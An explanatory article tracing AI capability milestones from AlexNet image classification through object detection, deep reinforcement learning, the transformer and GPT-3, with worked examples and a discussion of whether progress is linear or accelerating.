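# AI capability milestones from image classification to multimodal models, and whether their pace is linear or accelerating

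## The six-step ladder and the question of pace

Since about 2012, artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced mainly through neural networks, computer programs that learn a task from examples. Histories of the period often present these advances as a ladder, an ordered, dated list of capability steps. Each step is a kind of task that AI systems came to perform, or a method that made such tasks possible. One common version has six steps and runs from programs that label photographs to programs that answer questions about text and pictures together. It is hard to settle whether the steps are coming closer together, as many readers infer from such lists, partly because the usual terms, "linear" and "accelerating", each have more than one meaning.

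### The six steps

1. Convolutional image classifiers, 2012: Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a network, now famous as AlexNet, that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.
2. Object detection and segmentation, 2013: Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, used such a network to find the objects in a picture and mark where each one is.
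3. Deep reinforcement learning, 2013: Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play video games from the screen image and the changes in the score.
4. The transformer, 2017: Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced a network design, at first for translation, that can take in all the words of a sentence at once instead of one after another.
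5. Text-to-image generation, 2021: Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, presented DALL-E, which produces a picture to match a written caption.
6. Multimodal models, 2023: OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) introduced a large model that accepts images as well as text and replies in text.

A list of milestones records only what systems could do by certain dates, and in what order. It does not imply that each step needed the one before. Girshick and colleagues built directly on the network of Krizhevsky's team, but the transformer does not use convolution, and DALL-E and GPT-4 are both transformers. The list also does not measure the size of any step or show that nobody had tried the task earlier. Ramesh and colleagues themselves trace modern text-to-image work back to 2015.

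A step can also count as "reached" after only partial success. The game-playing method of Mnih and colleagues has a place on the ladder, although it beat a human expert on only three of the seven games they tried.

### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is essentially a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Successive layers combine these numbers using multiplication, addition and a few other simple operations, and the last layer outputs numbers such as a score for each possible label. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is useless.

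Training fits the weights to data by gradient descent. The computer takes some training examples, measures the error of the output, and works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error and repeats this with more examples, often millions of times.

A network with a single weight illustrates the arithmetic. Its output is the weight times the input. Suppose the weight starts at 1 and the right answer for an input of 2 is 6. The output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The derivative of the squared error with respect to the weight is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, which is negative, so increasing the weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76. Further rounds bring the weight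 close to 3, where the error is zero. AlexNet had 60 million weights, and researchers fitted the networks behind all six steps of the ladder in this general way.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The best-known early example is the ImageNet challenge, an annual image-recognition contest that began in 2010. Every team trained on the same 1.2 million or so labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored every entry on the same held-out pictures. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits this shared data and scoring, more than the size of the dataset, with driving progress.

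The usual score was top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' report on the contest, reports winning errors of 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 (the AlexNet entry) and 6.7% in 2014. The categories changed before 2012, though the number of categories and training images stayed the same. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the classification contest ended.

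A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people obtained on a benchmark, and the group may be very small. According to *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), the usual figure for ImageNet, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes from one annotator who had practised on the validation images and worked with 13 example pictures beside each category name. The paper presents its own result as the first published one to beat that figure, but cautions that this does not make machine vision better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

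GPT-4 was compared with a different group, the people who sit a given examination. OpenAI placed the model at about the 90th percentile of test takers on a simulated bar exam, but below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The company also called GPT-4 less capable than humans in many real-world situations. "Human level" in a ladder therefore means the level of certain people on a certain test.

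### Training compute and orders of magnitude

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, however fast the computer performs them. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022) defines one FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers.

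The totals differ so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. The first and last entries in the following table come from Henshall (2023), *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*. They are the Perceptron, an early neural network that learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, and GPT-4.

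| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1957 | about 7 × 10⁵ | Henshall |
| AlexNet (images) | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | Our World in Data |
| Transformer, large version (translation) | 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | Vaswani and colleagues |
| PaLM (Google's language model) | 2022 | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Our World in Data |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Henshall |

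GPT-4 took about 45 million times as much compute to train as AlexNet. This ratio relies on an estimate for GPT-4, because OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute.

Compute measures what developers put into a model, which is related to what the model can do but not the same. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of its error at guessing the next piece of a text, by extrapolating from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI added that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

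Popular accounts sometimes treat growth in training compute as growth in capability. The World Economic Forum (2024), in a list of AI milestones, described AI as getting twice as powerful every six months. Six months is the doubling time that Our World in Data gives for training compute, but that figure does not show that the systems became twice as capable.

### Two senses of "linear", two of "accelerating"

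One way to judge the pace of a ladder is by the calendar time between successive steps. The pace is linear if these intervals are equal, giving a constant number of steps per year, and accelerating if they shrink.

The other way is to score the systems on some scale, such as a benchmark, and look at the gain per year. Here "linear" means that the score rises by the same amount every year, and "accelerating" means that the yearly gain grows. "Constant pace" is a less ambiguous name for the linear case in either sense.

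The two senses can give different answers for the same history. Suppose AI systems gain exactly ten points a year on some scale, and a historian records a capability step at 40, 60, 70 and 75 points. The intervals between steps are two years, one year and half a year. The pace on the scale is constant, and the ladder accelerates only because the historian placed the later steps closer together.

Even on one scale, there is a further choice to make. For example, suppose a score is 10, 20, 40 and 80 in four successive years.

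| Year | Score | Gain in points | Ratio to the year before | Logarithm (base ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | – | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 2 | 1.9 |

The four yearly scores are 10, 20, 40 and 80. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal differences, the curve bends upward because the gains grow from 10 to 20 to 40 points, so the series accelerates. The same series is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. The score doubles each year, so each point sits the same distance above the last (0.3 on the base-ten logarithm). Both plots are correct. If each score counts as a capability step, the ladder is also linear, because the steps are all one year apart.

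Exponential growth is growth by a constant ratio. If AI progress is exponential, it accelerates on an ordinary axis and keeps a constant pace on a logarithmic one. For a series to accelerate on the logarithmic axis too, the ratios have to grow, as in 10, 20, 60, 240.

Growth in training compute has accelerated. According to Our World in Data, the compute used to train AI systems doubled roughly every 20 months for six decades, then about every six months from around 2010. Annual growth rose from a factor of about 1.5 to a factor of four, and the line steepens even on a chart where each grid line marks a hundredfold increase.

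### Why forecasters care

The readings diverge quickly after the last data point. In the toy series, the score would reach 1,000 if it kept doubling for 3.6 years after the fourth point, but would take 23 years if it kept rising by 40 points a year, the most recent gain.

Intervals pose the same problem. In an invented ladder with steps in 2000, 2008, 2012 and 2014, the average interval is a little under five years, so a forecaster who relies on the average expects the next step in late 2018. A forecaster who notices that each interval is half the previous one expects it in 2015. If the halving continued, there would be infinitely many more steps before 2016, so the pattern cannot hold for long, though it may still predict the next step.

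Published forecasts differ in a similar way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends to 2030 a doubling time of about seven months, fitted to data from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, AI systems would become roughly ten times as capable every two years and more than 1,000 times as capable within six. The paper leaves open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

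Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, dispute that the growth is exponential. They used data from METR, an organisation that measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. They fitted the data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose growth speeds up until an inflection point and then slows down, and their fit put the inflection point in the past. The early part of a sigmoid is hard to tell from an exponential, so a short record can fit both. Ge and colleagues presented their curve as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, and said they were not making a rigorous forecast of their own.

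*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single score per model and extends the trend three years ahead. The projected gain is 1.8 units, twice the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. On METR's measure, this corresponds to tasks that would take a skilled person 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The same method, applied in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed.

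## From image classification to game playing, 2012 to 2016

The first three milestones came close together. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, a paper on object detection followed in November 2013, and one on Atari games appeared that December. Both papers took convolution from image classification, and neither drew on the other, so object detection and game playing look more like separate extensions of image classification than successive steps.

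### Convolution on a small grid

Before 2012, most vision researchers hand-designed the rules that turned pixels into features, such as counts of the edges pointing in each direction within a block of the image. The program learned only the last step, from features to labels. A convolutional network learns the features too. It slides a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel underneath and adds up the products.

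The image below is dark on the left and bright on the right, and the filter has four weights.

```
image         filter      output

0 0 9 9       -1  1       0 18 0
0 0 9 9       -1  1       0 18 0
0 0 9 9                   0 18 0
0 0 9 9
```

In the top left corner the filter covers four zeros, so the output is 0. One column further right it covers two zeros and two nines, and the output is (−1 × 0) + (1 × 9) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 9) = 18. In the last column it covers four nines, which cancel out, so the output is 0 again. The output is large only along the boundary, so this filter detects vertical edges. Gradient descent finds such weights during training, so nobody has to choose them. After training, AlexNet's first filters responded to edges of particular orientations and to blobs of colour. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so they respond to combinations of edges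 and eventually to parts of objects.

The layer uses the same four weights at all nine positions, which is called weight sharing. If each of the nine outputs had its own weight for each of the 16 pixels, the layer would need 144 weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, or about 35,000 weights. If each output had its own weight for each input, that layer would need about 44 billion.

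Pooling then shrinks the output. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window, so a 3 × 3 window over the output above gives 18. If the edge moved one column to the right, the result would still be 18. Pooling thus makes a classifier less sensitive to small shifts but discards exact positions.

### AlexNet and the 2012 contest

The network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* has five convolutional layers, some followed by pooling, and then three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The final layer turns 1,000 scores into probabilities, one per category. Between layers, the network replaces every negative number with zero. This function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), sped up training. On a set of small photographs, a four-layer test network with ReLUs reached 25% training error six times faster than one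 with the older S-shaped function.

With 60 million weights and only 1.2 million training pictures, the network could easily have overfitted, which means learning the quirks of the training pictures instead of patterns that carry over to new ones. To counter this, Krizhevsky's team trained it on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, which multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar. They also used dropout, which switches off each neuron in certain layers with a probability of one half at every training step, so that no neuron can depend on particular others. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

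One such network had a top-5 error of 18.2%. Averaging five of them reduced the error to 16.4%, and adding two more, which the team had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection, reduced it to 15.3%. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2% with hand-designed features. Histories quote both 15.3% and 16.4% for AlexNet. The lower figure relies on extra training data, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison with the runner-up.

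Researchers used convolutional networks heavily in the 1990s and then largely abandoned them. Krizhevsky's team later wrote that deep networks had lacked labelled data and computing power. They gave much of the credit for their result to the pioneers who had spent years developing convolutional networks, and said that the builders of ImageNet had supplied the essential missing ingredient, a large labelled dataset. The first milestone therefore marks 2012 as the year data and hardware became sufficient for an old method, helped by some newer tricks such as dropout.

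Other teams switched quickly. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the vast majority of entries in 2013 were deep convolutional networks. The winning errors kept falling:

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Cut in points | Cut as a share of the previous error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
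| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 (ResNet) | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% |

The error rate fell by far the most in 2012 when measured in percentage points, but it fell by a larger share of the previous year's rate in both 2014 and 2015.

### Residual connections and the human estimate

After 2012, the winners used ever deeper networks, but simply adding more layers stopped working. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared an 18-layer network with a 34-layer one on ImageNet. The deeper network's first guess was wrong for 28.5% of images, against 27.9% for the shallower one. The deeper network also had a higher error on its training images, so overfitting was not the cause. It could in principle have matched the shallower network by using 18 layers in the same way and passing numbers through the other 16 unchanged, but gradient descent failed to find that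 solution.

The remedy was a shortcut that carries the input of a small group of layers around the group and adds it to the group's output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input, F(x) is what the layers compute from it, and y is the result. The layers have to learn only the difference between input and output, which the paper calls the residual. If the output should equal the input, the weights only have to shrink towards zero, whereas ordinary layers would have to learn to copy the input exactly. The shortcut adds no weights and almost no computation. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, almost three points lower than that of an 18-layer network that also had them.

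Kaiming He and colleagues then trained a network with 152 layers, which still needed less computation per image than the 16-layer VGG network, a popular design from the previous year. A combination of six such residual networks, or ResNets, won the 2015 contest. On a smaller set of images, however, a 1,202-layer ResNet had a higher test error than a 110-layer one (7.9% against 6.4%), even though it trained without difficulty. The researchers attributed this to overfitting.

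ResNet's 3.57% error rate is below the usual human figure of 5.1%, but that figure is rough, and estimates of human error on ImageNet range from 2.4% to 12.0% depending on how one counts. The contest's organisers tested two expert annotators. The first, whose error rate was 5.1%, practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures at about one a minute. The second practised on 100 pictures and got 12.0% of 258 test pictures wrong, in nearly half of those cases because they had not considered the right category. Of the 204 pictures that both people labelled, both got 2.4% wrong.

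The human error rate of 5.1% is also uncertain because it rests on about 77 mistakes in 1,500 pictures. The usual 95% margin on such a count is about 1.1 percentage points either way. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94% in February 2015, well within that margin, so it is hard to say that its network beat even the one annotator. ResNet's error rate, reported ten months later, falls outside the margin. *Introduction to Computer Vision* says ResNet was the first to pass the human figure. The February result came first, but the book's claim is defensible if only differences larger than the margin count.

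People and networks also made different mistakes. More than a third of the better annotator's errors came from confusing similar categories, often among the contest's more than 120 dog breeds. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, rarely made such errors. About a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, but the annotator made no errors of that kind.

### Why "where" is harder than "what"

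A classifier produces one list of labels for a whole picture, while an object detector has to draw a box around each object and name it. The number of objects isn't given in advance, and most of the possible boxes contain only background. At a workshop on the 2012 contest, researchers argued vigorously over how far AlexNet's success would carry over to object detection.

There were good reasons to doubt that classification networks would work for detection. Convolutional layers and pooling help a classifier, but they blur the positions that a detector needs. In the network that Girshick and colleagues used, each unit in the upper layers depends on a patch of 195 × 195 pixels, and neighbouring patches are 32 pixels apart. Training data was also scarce, because drawing boxes around objects takes more work than labelling a whole image.

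Scoring a detector is also more complicated, since a box can be partly right. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box fits the true one by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If a predicted box of 10 × 10 pixels is shifted 5 pixels sideways from a true box of the same size, the two share 50 square pixels and together cover 150, so the IoU is 0.33. With a shift of only 2 pixels, the IoU is 80/120, or 0.67. Researchers often count a box as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5, so only the box shifted by 2 pixels would pass.

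Mean average precision (mAP) combines these verdicts into one score. The scorer ranks all boxes for one class, say dogs, by the detector's confidence and goes down the list. Each time a box captures a new dog, the scorer notes the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. If the pictures contain three dogs and the ranked boxes are right, wrong, right, right, the precision values at the three successes are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, and their average is 0.81. A dog that the detector never finds contributes zero. The mean of these averages over all classes is the mAP, usually written as a percentage. Benchmarks calculate the averages slightly differently.

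### R-CNN and its faster successors

Girshick's team avoided the problem of blurred positions by running a classifier many times. Their system, R-CNN (regions with CNN features, where CNN stands for convolutional neural network), works in four stages:

1. An older program called selective search marks about 2,000 regions of the picture that might contain some object.
2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region into a square of 227 × 227 pixels.
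3. A convolutional network of AlexNet's design turns each square into 4,096 numbers.
4. A simple classifier for each kind of object scores those numbers, and R-CNN discards boxes that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring box.

The team dealt with the shortage of data by reusing a classifier's weights. They first trained the network on ImageNet's 1.2 million whole-picture labels. They then replaced its 1,000-way output layer with one for "background" and the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, the standard detection benchmark of the time, and continued training on regions from detection pictures. This second round, called fine-tuning, added 8 percentage points of mAP.

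On the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC, R-CNN reached a mean average precision of 53.7%, while the best earlier system scored 40.4%. A system that used the same region proposals as R-CNN but hand-designed features scored 35.1%. R-CNN scored 50.2% even without its final adjustment of the boxes, so most of its improvement over that system came from the network's features.

ResNet gave further evidence that detection depended on classification. Kaiming He and colleagues replaced the VGG network inside Faster R-CNN, a later detector of the same family, with a 101-layer ResNet and left the detection method unchanged. On COCO, a harder benchmark, mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 rose from 21.2% to 27.2%. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the same ResNet detector scores 48.4%, so a more lenient scoring rule can make a capability look nearly twice as advanced.

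R-CNN was slow because it ran the network separately on each of the 2,000 regions. Finding the regions and computing their features took 13 seconds per picture on a graphics card. With the larger VGG network, detection took 47 seconds, according to *Object Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015) removed most of this duplicated work by running the convolutional layers once over the whole picture. This produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, and Fast R-CNN cuts out the part of it that belongs to each region. To bring these parts to one size, it divides each into a fixed number of cells and keeps the largest value in every cell, a form of max pooling. Detection then took 0.3 seconds, not counting the time to find the regions.

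Finding the regions was now the slow part. *Faster R-CNN* (2015) replaced selective search with a small network that works on the same feature map. As *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) explains, this network starts from "anchor boxes" of several preset sizes and proportions. It scores how likely each box is to contain an object of any kind and shifts the box's edges to fit better. The detector's second stage then names the objects in the most promising boxes.

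*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) dropped the two stages. Its system, YOLO, passes the whole picture through one network once and outputs a set of boxes with class probabilities. It ran at 45 pictures per second, and a smaller version ran at 155, fast enough for live video. YOLO placed its boxes less accurately than the best detectors of the time but mistook background for objects less often.

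YOLO processed 45 pictures per second, almost 600 times as fast as R-CNN, which took 13 seconds per picture about a year and a half earlier. The two did not necessarily run on the same hardware. The six-step ladder does not show this gain because it has only one entry for the whole period, dated 2013.

### Labelling every pixel

Segmentation traces an object's exact outline instead of drawing a box around it. Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel a class, so two overlapping sheep form a single region labeled "sheep", while instance segmentation marks each sheep separately.

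*Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) converted existing image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG, to label each pixel. A fully connected layer accepts only one size of image and mixes all positions together. Converting these layers to convolutional ones let the network take an image of any size and produce a grid of class scores. The deep layers give only a coarse grid, so the network combines them with earlier layers, which hold finer detail. The converted networks kept the weights they had learned as classifiers, and fine-tuning adapted them to the new task.

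The usual score is pixel IoU averaged over classes. The IoU for a class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the true outline assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them does. On PASCAL VOC 2012, Long and colleagues reached 62.2%, a relative gain of 20% over the previous best, and their network took less than a fifth of a second to process a typical image.

Medical images posed a different difficulty, because labelled examples are few and look quite unlike everyday photographs. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, used a network with one half that shrinks the image to capture context and another that enlarges it back to full size. Direct links copy feature maps from the first half to the second, which restores the fine positional detail lost in shrinking. They enlarged their very small training set by distorting its images in many ways. With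 35 partially labelled microscope images, U-Net reached an IoU of 0.92, the best result of 2015, according to *U-Net and its variants for Medical Image Segmentation* (2022).

Instance segmentation combined the two lines of work. *Mask R-CNN* (2017) adds a third output to Faster R-CNN, an outline for each region alongside the box and the class. Fast and Faster R-CNN rounded each region's edges to the nearest grid cell when cutting the region out of the feature map. If one cell stands for 16 pixels, an edge at position 2.6 moves to 3, an error of more than 6 pixels. That error matters little for a box, but it makes an outline less accurate. Mask R-CNN instead keeps the fractional position and calculates a weighted average of the nearest grid values, a change that the paper describes as key to good outlines.

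Later systems let users specify what to segment. Meta's Segment Anything Model (2023) outlines whatever object a user clicks on, and its 2024 successor follows the object through a video. The third version, from late 2025, also takes a short phrase and outlines every object in the picture that matches it.

### Learning from a score

Every system described so far learned from correct answers that people had supplied, whether labels, boxes or outlines. In a game, nobody tells the player which joystick movement was right, and points may arrive long after the move that earned them. Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that deals with this situation. The program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually comes to prefer those that lead to more reward.

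Mnih and colleagues used a form of it called Q-learning. The quantity Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in situation s and playing well from then on. After each move, the program corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this formula,

- s is the current situation and a the action taken in it;
- r is the reward that followed immediately, such as points scored;
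- s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action a′ available there;
- γ (gamma) is a discount between 0 and 1, which makes distant rewards count for less;
- α (alpha) is the step size, which sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the program estimates a move's value at 2. The move earns 1 point and leads to a situation whose best move is estimated at 5. With γ = 0.9, the move's value based on this new evidence is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, from 2 to 2.35. Over many games, these updates spread the value of a reward back to the earlier moves that made it possible.

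For a very simple game, the program could keep the estimates in a table. A video game has far too many possible screens for that, so a convolutional network replaces the table. The network receives the screen and outputs an estimate for each joystick action, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to shrink the gap in the square brackets. Mnih's team called the system a deep Q-network, or DQN.

Simple versions of this scheme can be unstable. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order keeps adjusting to the current part of the game and can lose what it learned earlier. DQN stores its experiences (situation, action, reward, next situation) and trains on random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. Each batch then mixes experiences from many stages of play, and the network can learn from the same experience more than once.

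TD-Gammon had mastered backgammon using reinforcement learning with a neural network about 20 years before DQN, and the DQN paper takes it as a starting point. DQN's input was new. *Learning to Play* (2026) identifies the achievement as learning joystick actions from raw pixels, with no hand-designed features. Mnih and colleagues say that the recent successes of deep learning in computer vision and speech recognition motivated them to try this. They took convolution and gradient descent on large amounts of data from vision, but did not need ImageNet's labels, a classifier's weights or anything from object detection.

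DQN used the same model design and training set-up for all the games, as *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) notes. It was more general than TD-Gammon in this respect, but some Atari games stayed hard for years. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to complete a long sequence of moves before scoring at all, so the reward r is almost always zero and provides almost no signal for the update. *Learning to Play* dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020, seven years after this step's date on the ladder.

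### AlphaGo

Computers took longer to master Go than chess. The board has 361 points, so the number of possible continuations quickly becomes unmanageable, and it is hard to judge from a position alone who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) addressed these two problems with two kinds of network. A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, which narrows the search to plausible moves. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the program does not have to play every line to the end.

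The policy and value networks are both convolutional networks that treat the board much as an image classifier treats a small picture. The policy network's training began with classification, in which it learned to predict the moves strong human players made in given positions. It then improved by reinforcement learning, playing against versions of itself and adjusting its weights to make winning moves more likely. The value network learned from self-play games to predict the winner. Silver and colleagues describe this combination of human examples and self-play as new.

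During a game, AlphaGo combines the networks in a tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves from the current position. Each round of the search starts at that position and repeatedly picks the move with the highest value of

Q + P / (1 + N)

where Q is the average result of earlier rounds that went through the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. (The full formula also scales the second term.) Suppose a move has Q = 0.50, P = 0.6 and nine visits. It scores 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56. A less obvious move with Q = 0.45, P = 0.3 and one visit scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, so the search tries that one next. The second term shrinks with every visit, and in the long run results count for more than the policy network's first impression.

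When a round reaches a position the search has not explored, AlphaGo evaluates it with the value network and by playing a quick game from there to the end. It then updates Q and N for every move along the path. After many rounds, it plays the move the search has visited most often.

Tree search came from older Go programs. The program must work out the position after every move it considers, so it needs exact knowledge of the rules, which DQN did not. AlphaGo shares convolution and the use of rewards with DQN, but it also relies on human examples, as image classifiers do, and on tree search, which is older than either.

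Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion five games to nil. This was the first time a program had defeated a professional on the full-sized board, which they said people had expected to take at least another decade. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one.

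## From the transformer to multimodal models, 2017 onwards

The last three entries on the ladder are the transformer (2017), text-to-image generation (2021) and multimodal models (2023). The transformer is an architecture, a plan for how the parts of a network connect, whereas the other entries are tasks or training methods. It is on the ladder because of what researchers later built with it, including the next two entries. It did not introduce a new task, since older networks could already translate.

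### Attention

Translation networks before 2017 were usually recurrent, meaning they processed a sentence one word at a time and updated an internal summary after each word. Each summary depended on the previous one, so a computer could not calculate them in parallel, and information from the first word had to be preserved through 19 updates to reach the twentieth. Many of these networks also had attention, which gave direct access to other words in the sentence. Vaswani and colleagues dropped the recurrence and relied on attention alone to relate words to one another.

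A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. Learned weights turn each token's vector into three new ones: a query, a key and a value. Comparing a word's query with the keys of all the words determines how much the word draws on each of them, and the values hold the information it draws. The whole calculation fits in one line:

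Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

In this formula,

- Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, which hold the queries, keys and values;
- QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key (multiply the matching entries and add up the results), which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions;
- d_k is the number of entries in each key;
- softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

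If the query for "bank" in "river bank flooded" is (2, 1, 0, 1), each key also has four entries, so √d_k is 2.

| Word | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |
| flooded | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (5, 5) |

The output for "bank" is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 10) + 0.090 × (5, 5) = (7.1, 2.9). Most of it comes from "river", so later layers can use it to distinguish a riverbank from a financial bank. The numbers are invented.

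Without the division by 2, "river" would get a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.665. The effect is stronger with longer keys, because dot products tend to grow with the number of entries. The 2017 model used keys with 64 entries and divided the dot products by 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word and leave almost no slope for gradient descent to follow.

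The model runs eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel in each attention layer, so it can relate a word to different words for different purposes. Attention ignores word order, so the model adds a position vector to each token's vector. It also uses shortcut connections like those in ResNet.

### Why the transformer trains quickly

Within a layer, the output for one word does not depend on the output for any other, so a graphics card can calculate them all at the same time. During training, the correct translation is already available, so the network can predict all its words at once, while a mask hides later words from each prediction. Once trained, the model still has to produce a new translation one word at a time.

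However, the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 tokens needs a million scores per head. By the paper's estimate, an attention layer needs on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd², where n is the number of tokens and d the length of the vectors. Attention therefore takes less computation for ordinary sentences. With 50 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, it needs about a tenth as many operations as a recurrent layer.

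Vaswani and colleagues measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in human translations. They compared their large model with the best earlier results, which came from ensembles, or combinations of several networks:

| Translation | Transformer | Best earlier ensemble | Training compute, transformer | Training compute, ensemble |
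|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 28.4 | 26.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| English to French | 41.8 | 41.3 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP |

In French, the transformer improved quality by half a point and needed only about a fiftieth of the compute. The smaller version of the model, which trained for 12 hours on eight graphics cards, beat the earlier systems in German (27.3) but trailed several of them in French (38.1). As a translation system, the transformer was a moderate improvement, but its efficiency mattered more because the same budget could now train a much larger model.

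### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Language models used this most directly. A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, and the text already contains that token, so nobody has to label anything. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. As p rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

The largest language models grew from about 100 million weights in 2018 to 17 billion in early 2020. That May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. Its training collection held around 500 billion tokens (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023), and training used 300 billion (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021, a regularly updated textbook).

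Earlier language models usually needed fine-tuning on thousands of examples for each new task. Brown and colleagues instead described the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues, and left the model's weights unchanged. A few-shot prompt contains solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one. A prompt for translating into French, for instance, lists some English words with their French equivalents and ends with an English word on its own. The most likely continuation is that word's French translation.

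On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat every fine-tuned system that also answered without looking anything up. Giving the model several examples, known as few-shot prompting, worked less well on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. On most tasks, examples helped more as the model got larger.

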